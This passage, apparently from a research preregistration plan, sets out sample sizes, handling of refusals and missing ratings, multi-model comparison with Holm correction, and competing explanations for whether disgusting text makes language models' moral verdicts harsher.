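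The proposed 100 passages and 300 wrongful acts give about an 89% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2, and about an 88% chance of showing equivalence if the true effect is zero. The study would be too small to detect an effect of 0.1, which would need around 300 passages of each kind. It would also be too small for a model as erratic as Llama-3.1-8B, because the standard error would be 0.14 and a negligible effect would give an inconclusive result. For such a model, the researchers should write more acts or accept that they can detect only large effects.

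All this depends on the assumed figure of 0.3, which has to be checked in a pilot. If passages differ by only 0.1, 12 of each kind would work as well as 100 do at 0.3.

Block two needs fewer materials because each act has its own emotional wording. The spread between acts therefore already includes differences between wordings, so there is no separate term for passages. Even if the raters reject half of the 300 sets, the remaining 150 are enough for the equivalence test at the smaller spread.

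Before registering the plan, the researchers should run the whole analysis on simulated data to check that its criteria can be met. *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026) describes a preregistered study that required p < 0.05 from a test on five pairs. The smallest p-value that test can produce with five pairs is 0.0625, so no result could have met the criterion. In an extension of that study, one effect was significant with 12 items (p = 0.021) but no longer significant with 25 (p = 0.65), which is a good reason to set the sample size in advance and not stop at the first significant result.

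### Refusals and unreadable answers

When a model refuses to answer or gives no readable rating, the researchers repeat the prompt once. If that fails too, they record the rating as missing and never substitute the midpoint of the scale. They report refusals separately for each kind of passage, because refusing more often after disgusting text is a change in behaviour even if the remaining ratings stay the same. Some refusals also depend on the act. In Huang's study, two dilemmas about animals triggered refusals in particular companies' models, so Huang analysed those dilemmas separately.

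The researchers then test how much the missing ratings could matter by filling the gaps twice, once with the values that would raise the primary contrast most and once with those that would lower it most. If the average rating is 4 and 2% of ratings are missing in each condition, filling the gaps with 7 after disgusting passages and 1 after neutral ones raises the contrast by 0.12 points (0.02 × 3 + 0.02 × 3). With 4% missing, the contrast could move by 0.24, more than the margin. If the two extremes lead to different conclusions, the researchers report the result as inconclusive.

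This rule is strict, but a modest number of missing answers can change the result substantially. Temkit's software could not read 7% of the replies, and under the two extreme assumptions the overall effect of -0.17 became -0.03 or -0.32. An earlier version of the software had missed some "yes" answers, which made the effect look smaller than it was. The registered plan should therefore also include the program that reads the ratings, after it has been checked against replies that people have read.

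### Testing several models

Four models would be a reasonable start: two leading closed models, a large open one and Gemma 3 4B. Gemma is old and small, but it showed the largest shift on Norm Bank. If the new passages have no effect on it, that is probably because the materials or method differ from those of Shaw and colleagues, and a null result in the stronger models would then call for more caution.

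Each model gets its own estimate and interval because four models are too few to treat as a sample of language models in general. In *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), three models rated the appropriateness of replies in a second language. The estimated variance between the models' average ratings was 0.077, but its confidence interval ran from 0.020 to 4.136. Lin recommends treating results from so few models as descriptions of those models only.

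To correct for testing four models, the researchers use the Holm procedure. They order the four p-values for the primary contrast from smallest to largest and compare them in turn with 0.05/4, 0.05/3, 0.05/2 and 0.05, stopping at the first that exceeds its threshold. The same correction applies to equivalence claims about individual models. A claim that the effect is negligible in all four models needs no correction, because all four equivalence tests have to succeed.

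For direct comparisons between models, *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) recommends analyzing all the models together, with model as a fixed effect and question as a random effect, and starting with a single test of whether any of them differ. Here, that test would check whether the difference between disgusting and neutral passages varies across models.

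### What each explanation predicts

The primary contrast can show that disgusting text changes verdicts, but it cannot show why. The researchers therefore register four further comparisons, with their own Holm correction:

- disgusting passages against sad ones
- the effect on moral verdicts against the effect on hotel rooms and other objects
- the absolute shift after neutral passages against the noise floor
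- disgust-laden descriptions against vivid ones, both in separate sessions and side by side

The second of these is less precise than the primary contrast because it combines the uncertainty of two effects. Its standard error would be between 0.06 and 0.09 points, depending on how similarly each passage affects acts and objects, so the smallest difference it could reliably detect would be about 0.18 to 0.25 points. Results for the separate kinds of act are exploratory, except for a planned test of disgusting against neutral passages on the 100 neutral acts, which is included because the moralization hypothesis makes a prediction about them.

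The table lists two versions of emotional bias, one specific to disgust and morality and one in which unpleasant text makes any answer more negative. More than one explanation may be true of the same model. For example, neutral passages could move its verdicts in both directions, while disgusting ones also make them harsher on average. A result counts as "no difference" only if it passes the equivalence test, and an inconclusive result does not refute any of the explanations.

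| Explanation | Prediction for unrelated passages | Prediction for descriptions with matched facts | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust biases moral verdicts | Harsher verdicts after disgusting passages than after neutral or sad ones, with a smaller effect on objects | Disgust-laden wording is harsher than vivid wording in separate sessions | No difference between disgusting and neutral passages, or equal effects of disgusting and sad ones, or equal effects on acts and objects |
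| Unpleasant text makes any answer more negative | Similar increases after disgusting and sad passages, for objects as well as acts | Disgust-laden wording makes verdicts harsher, because it is unpleasant | No difference between disgusting and neutral passages, or harsher verdicts on acts with no change for objects |
| The model reads the wording reasonably | No passage moves verdicts beyond the noise floor | No difference between the three versions, but a harsher verdict when a relevant fact changes | A shift after unrelated passages, or a shift between matched descriptions that disappears side by side |
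| Almost any change of text moves verdicts | Neutral passages move verdicts beyond the noise floor, in both directions, and disgusting ones add no net shift | Vivid and disgust-laden wording move individual verdicts about equally, with no net difference | Neutral passages stay within the noise floor, or disgusting passages add a net shift of more than 0.2 points |
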